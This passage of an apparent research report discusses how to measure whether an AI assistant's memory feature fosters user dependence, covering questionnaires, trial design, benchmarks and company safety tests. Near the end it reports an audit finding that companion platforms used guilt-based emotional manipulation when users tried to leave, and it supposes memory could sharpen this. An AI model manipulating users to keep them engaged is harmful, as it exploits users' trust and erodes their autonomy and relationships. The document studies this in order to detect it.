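| Change in weekly hours with friends and family | +0.5 | −2.0 |
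| Solved a practice problem without the assistant | 71% | 48% |
| Reached the goal they set at the start | 44% | 23% |

A company that published only the bond score could present the two products as equals. Real results would rarely be this clear. A product might help more people reach their goals but also reduce their time with friends by two hours a week, so the developer should decide beforehand which losses are unacceptable. Even results as bad as Product B's wouldn't prove that the product caused the harm, since it may attract people who were already withdrawing.

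### Dependence questionnaires

Several questionnaires are meant to measure dependence directly. One of the better studied is the LLM-D12, in which people rate twelve statements from 1 to 6. Half the statements concern instrumental dependency, meaning reliance on a model for tasks and decisions ("Without it, I feel less confident when making decisions"). The other half concern relationship dependency, such as using the model for company.

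Tran, El-Haj and colleagues (2026), in *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency*, tested the scale on 386 adults in Spain. People answered the statements within each of its two subscales consistently, with Cronbach's alphas (a measure of consistency that normally runs from 0 to 1) of 0.86 and 0.85. Two subscales fitted the answers much better than a single scale did, as in earlier English and Arabic versions. *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model* (2026) dropped one statement but kept the two subscales.

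However, the fit was only fair. The RMSEA, a measure of misfit, was 0.10, and the researchers had used 0.08 as their example of poor fit when they planned the study. They argue that the RMSEA exaggerates misfit in small models, and two other indices were acceptable.

Consistent answers also don't show that a scale detects harm. Tran and colleagues found that people who scored higher on either subscale also reported more trust in their model and more signs of internet addiction on other questionnaires, but they didn't test whether high scorers had lost skills or friends. Trust is part of the bond, so a better alliance might raise a dependence score by itself. Memory might too, because the scale counts self-disclosure, with the statement "I share details about my private life with it". Tran and colleagues accept that dependency in their sense need not mean that anything is wrong.

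The average scores were about 16 for instrumental dependency and 13 for relationship dependency, on subscales that run from 6 to 36. The study admitted only people who used a model almost daily or felt significantly dependent on one, so these averages are not norms for the public.

Most rival scales borrow from research on addiction. The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale follows psychiatric criteria, and a six-item scale for conversational AI adapts one for social media. Tran and colleagues object that such scales usually measure every kind of reliance along one dimension, so someone who uses a model to work faster may score the same as someone who uses it to cope with loneliness. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* raises a similar concern and adds that some scales built around emotional attachment don't measure dependence at all.

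A very consistent scale can have this problem. *Narcissistic traits and emotional dependence on large language models among adolescents* adapted five statements from scales about human relationships and robots to refer to language models. Among 1,622 adolescents, the scale's alpha, a measure of internal consistency, was 0.948. A value that high can also mean that the five statements have nearly the same meaning.

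The AI Attachment Scale, which Kasturiratna and Hartanto developed with 1,259 people, looks more useful for testing memory. According to *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, the scale separates emotional closeness from social substitution (talking to AI in place of people). A developer could accept some increase in closeness but should worry about any increase in substitution.

Research on human care supports measuring alliance and dependence separately. *Patients’ care dependency in mental health care* compared five possible aspects of dependency with how dependent patients said they were on their treatment. The feeling of having no alternatives had the strongest correlation (0.60), and the emotional bond had one of the weakest (0.24). Patients with a stronger bond were also slightly less passive (−0.16). These correlations come from patients, not software users, but they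 suggest adding a simple question to any test of an assistant about whom else users could turn to.

### Twelve studies without proof of attachment or addiction

A recent review of 12 studies on social robots and chatbots found that people formed bonds that mattered to them, but that the studies did not establish true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. A team led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo published the review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, and Dolan (2026) describes it in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*.

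The review defines attachment and problematic use strictly. In attachment theory, a person who is attached to someone wants to stay close to them, turns to them in distress, uses them as a secure base for exploring the world, and suffers when separated from them. Problematic use means losing control over a habit, letting it crowd out other priorities, or continuing it despite real harm. Seeking reassurance from a chatbot doesn't meet that standard by itself.

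One of the 12 studies surveyed students who used Replika. About 90% reported loneliness, and 90% felt at least moderate social support from the app. The students might have turned to Replika in distress, but these figures can't show whether it helped them do anything difficult outside the app.

The review found a lack of proof that people become attached or addicted, but this doesn't show that nobody does. The reviewers don't claim to have found every relevant study. They had lost the records of their original database search, so they rechecked each study, removed two sources and added one. The literature they covered ends in 2025 and includes robots and scripted chatbots, so it offers little evidence about an assistant that has remembered someone for two years.

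Some clinicians think of chatbot dependence as a possible addiction. Treuer and Incze (2026) argue for this in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, drawing on emerging clinical observations, though their article is a viewpoint, not a trial. UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* summarises a study of 334 Reddit posts whose writers called themselves addicted or feared they were. The researchers found signs that some writers couldn't stop thinking about the chatbot, became anxious when they tried to quit, or had trouble at work or in their studies. Such posts can't show how common the problem is. Shen (2026), one of the researchers, acknowledges that critics see too little evidence of impairment, but doesn't want real problems to go undiagnosed.

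For a developer, the secure base is the most useful of the four signs of attachment, because it distinguishes a helpful bond from one that only comforts. The assistant has worked as a secure base if the woman talks to it about the letter and then sends the letter, but it has only been a refuge if she talks about the letter every night and never sends it.

Separation distress needs the same care. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* compares Replika users' reactions to losing erotic role play with withdrawal, but ordinary grief can look much the same in the first week. The editorial on irreplaceable AI proposes that the warning sign is a lasting inability to adapt. Testers can detect this only by following people after they lose access.

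### A trial that continues after access ends

A good trial should randomly assign users to an assistant with memory turned on or off. Unlike in Google DeepMind's trial, both groups should get the same instructions, and only the contents of the memory should differ. A third group, whose assistant remembers only goals, tasks and corrections, would test whether memory can support the work without strengthening the bond.

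Participants should choose how often to use the assistant, because memory's main effect may be to bring people back. Researchers then have to compare everyone by assigned group, including people who hardly used the assistant. Comparing only frequent users would undo the benefit of random assignment, since memory may have determined who became a frequent user.

New and existing users need separate trials. Turning memory off for someone who has had it for a year is itself a loss, so any difference between existing users with and without memory might reflect the pain of losing it rather than the benefit of having it.

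A reasonable schedule would be six months of use, one month without access and a final check three months later. Suppose the memory group sleeps better than the other group during the six months. The month without access could then go three ways:

- If the memory group still sleeps better, its members have probably learned something that lasts.
- If the two groups become equal, the benefit depended on access, as it does with reading glasses. That may be acceptable if access is secure.
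- If the memory group now sleeps worse than the other, memory has probably weakened people's ability to cope, or losing the assistant has upset them. The final check helps to tell these apart, because distress at a loss should fade.

Researchers can't responsibly cut off someone in crisis just to measure the effect. They would have to announce the pause at the start, provide a person to contact, and exempt people at high risk. Those exemptions make the results less complete for the people who most need protection. The four-week trial by Fang and colleagues shows that researchers can recruit nearly a thousand people for daily use, but a six-month trial will cost far more and lose more participants.

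### How many people a trial needs

For two groups of equal size, the usual formula is:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

Here d is the smallest difference worth detecting, in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size if it exists.

for d = 0.30: 15.7 ÷ 0.09 ≈ 175 per group

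for d = 0.10: 15.7 ÷ 0.01 ≈ 1,570 per group

Detecting an effect a third as large requires nine times as many people. With about 330 people per group, DeepMind's trial had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.22, so it could easily have missed one of 0.10.

A trial needs more people than these numbers suggest if some will drop out or if it has several main outcomes. Each outcome then needs a stricter threshold, because six independent tests would otherwise give at least one false alarm 26% of the time. Measuring the outcome at the start lowers the number needed by removing some of the differences between people. The table gives rounded numbers per group.

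| | d = 0.30 | d = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic formula | 175 | 1,570 |
| One in five participants drops out | 220 | 1,960 |
| Six main outcomes instead of one | 270 | 2,420 |
| Starting scores correlate at 0.6 with final scores | 110 | 1,000 |

### Small averages and vulnerable minorities

An effect of 0.10 standard deviations is too small for most users to notice, but it can matter in a product with hundreds of millions of users. Suppose dependence scores follow a bell curve and the top 2% of users have a serious problem. If memory raises everyone's score by that much, the share above the same line grows to about 2.5%, which adds roughly half a million people for every 100 million users.

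The same average could also arise if memory raised the scores of 5% of users by two standard deviations and left everyone else's unchanged, since 0.05 × 2 = 0.10. A developer would want to change the default for everyone in the first case, but in the second it would make more sense to find and protect the people at risk. Researchers should therefore publish the full distribution of score changes.

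Rare harms need large trials of their own. If a serious problem affects 1% of people without memory and 2% with it, the formula for comparing two shares gives:

people per group = 7.85 × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98) ÷ 0.01² ≈ 2,320

Researchers can instead recruit people who seem vulnerable. Dolan cites a study in which people who tend to worry about rejection reported more problematic chatbot use, particularly if they saw the AI as humanlike. If such people make up a tenth of the public, a general trial needs 1,750 participants per group to include 175 of them. A trial that recruits them directly needs only 175 per group, but it needs better safeguards.

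### INTIMA and simulated users

Before running a trial with people, a developer can test how the model responds to users. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) is a benchmark for companionship behaviour, based on psychological theory and user data. Its 368 prompts cover 31 behaviours in four categories. The researchers classified each answer as reinforcing companionship, maintaining boundaries or neutral.

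INTIMA tested Gemma-3, Phi-4, o3-mini and Claude-4, which newer models have since replaced. Answers that reinforced companionship were much more common than answers that maintained boundaries, although the models differed markedly. A reinforcing answer isn't always bad, since someone who has just lost a parent may need warmth more than a reminder that the assistant is software. INTIMA scores answers to separate prompts, so it doesn't test how a model uses memories of a user.

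*Beyond Small Talk* (October 2026) extends INTIMA to longer conversations in which simulated people disclose personal matters. Three AI judges rate each reply on ten behaviours as low, medium or high, and the main analysis covers agreement with the user, claims to be humanlike, isolation from others and attempts to keep the user talking. The three judges gave three different ratings in only about 1.6% of cases. This is less impressive if most replies deserve a "low", because the judges would then agree almost by default. The judges also see only one disclosure and one reply at a time, so it is hard for them to notice a pattern that develops over weeks.

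Researchers could easily adapt INTIMA to test memory by running every prompt with an empty memory, with the simulated user's own history and with a stranger's history. They could then repeat the test after 10, 30 and 60 sessions to see whether the replies become more possessive as the history grows. CARE, MIST and MemSyco-Bench already test stored memories, but they focus more on sycophancy and the timing of support than on companionship.

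A separate test should cover how the assistant responds when users say goodbye. According to Harvard D3, an audit of five major companion platforms found that all of them used emotional manipulation, such as guilt, when users tried to leave. Memory could make this more effective, because an assistant that knows about the silent sister can mention her just as the woman is about to log off. Simulated conversations can show whether a model does this, but not whether real users become dependent or lose touch with friends.

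### What the laboratories test

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced a test for emotional reliance, which uses a set of conversations to check whether a model's answers break the company's rules on unhealthy dependence or attachment to ChatGPT. A month later, with GPT-5.1, OpenAI added the test to its standard pre-release safety tests.

The main safety table in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) has eight categories, and emotional reliance isn't one of them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) includes it among six tests for users under 18. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all six, though its largest gains were on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges. OpenAI chose difficult cases for these tests, so the scores don't show how often such failures happen in ordinary use.

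OpenAI's description of the emotional reliance test doesn't mention memory. The company does run some tests on self-harm and violence with what it calls safety context, which combines warning signs from several conversations. It could test emotional reliance in a similar way by giving the model several months of a consenting user's memories.

Anthropic's account of how it protects users' well-being concentrates on suicide, self-harm and sycophancy. Anthropic's standard safety tests for Claude Mythos 5.1 also covered user well-being, and the company described the overall results as mixed compared with Mythos 5. Neither account includes a separate score for dependence that builds up over repeated conversations.

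An assistant could pass all these tests by never discouraging other relationships, and a user might still stop calling her friends because the assistant is easier to talk to.

### Monitoring after release

Companies can estimate how common emotional use is from their own traffic. Anthropic found that about 3% of conversations with Claude were emotional, and that companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5%. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of emotional reliance, according to AIgazine. The two companies' figures aren't comparable, because Anthropic counted conversations and OpenAI counted people.

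Anthropic found that Claude pushed back on the user in fewer than 10% of coaching and counselling conversations. A company could compare that rate with memory on and off. If Claude pushed back less often with memory on, this would be an early sign that memory was making it too agreeable.

Developers could check this before release with OpenAI's deployment simulation. The company takes past conversations, has the new model rewrite the last reply, and counts how many replies break its rules. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the simulation predicted that unacceptable answers on mental health would fall from about 0.03% to 0.02% of replies. Running it twice, with and without the stored memories, would show how memory changes the model's replies in realistic conversations. It couldn't show how people would respond, because the simulation stops after one reply.

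A company could test the effects of memory by giving the feature to a random 95% of consenting new users, making the other 5% wait six months, and then surveying both groups about their goals, friendships and ability to manage alone. Even 5% of a large product's new users would be enough to detect an effect of 0.10. Comparing people who leave memory on with those who turn it off would be much easier but much less informative, since those who turn it off may already be more private or less attached.
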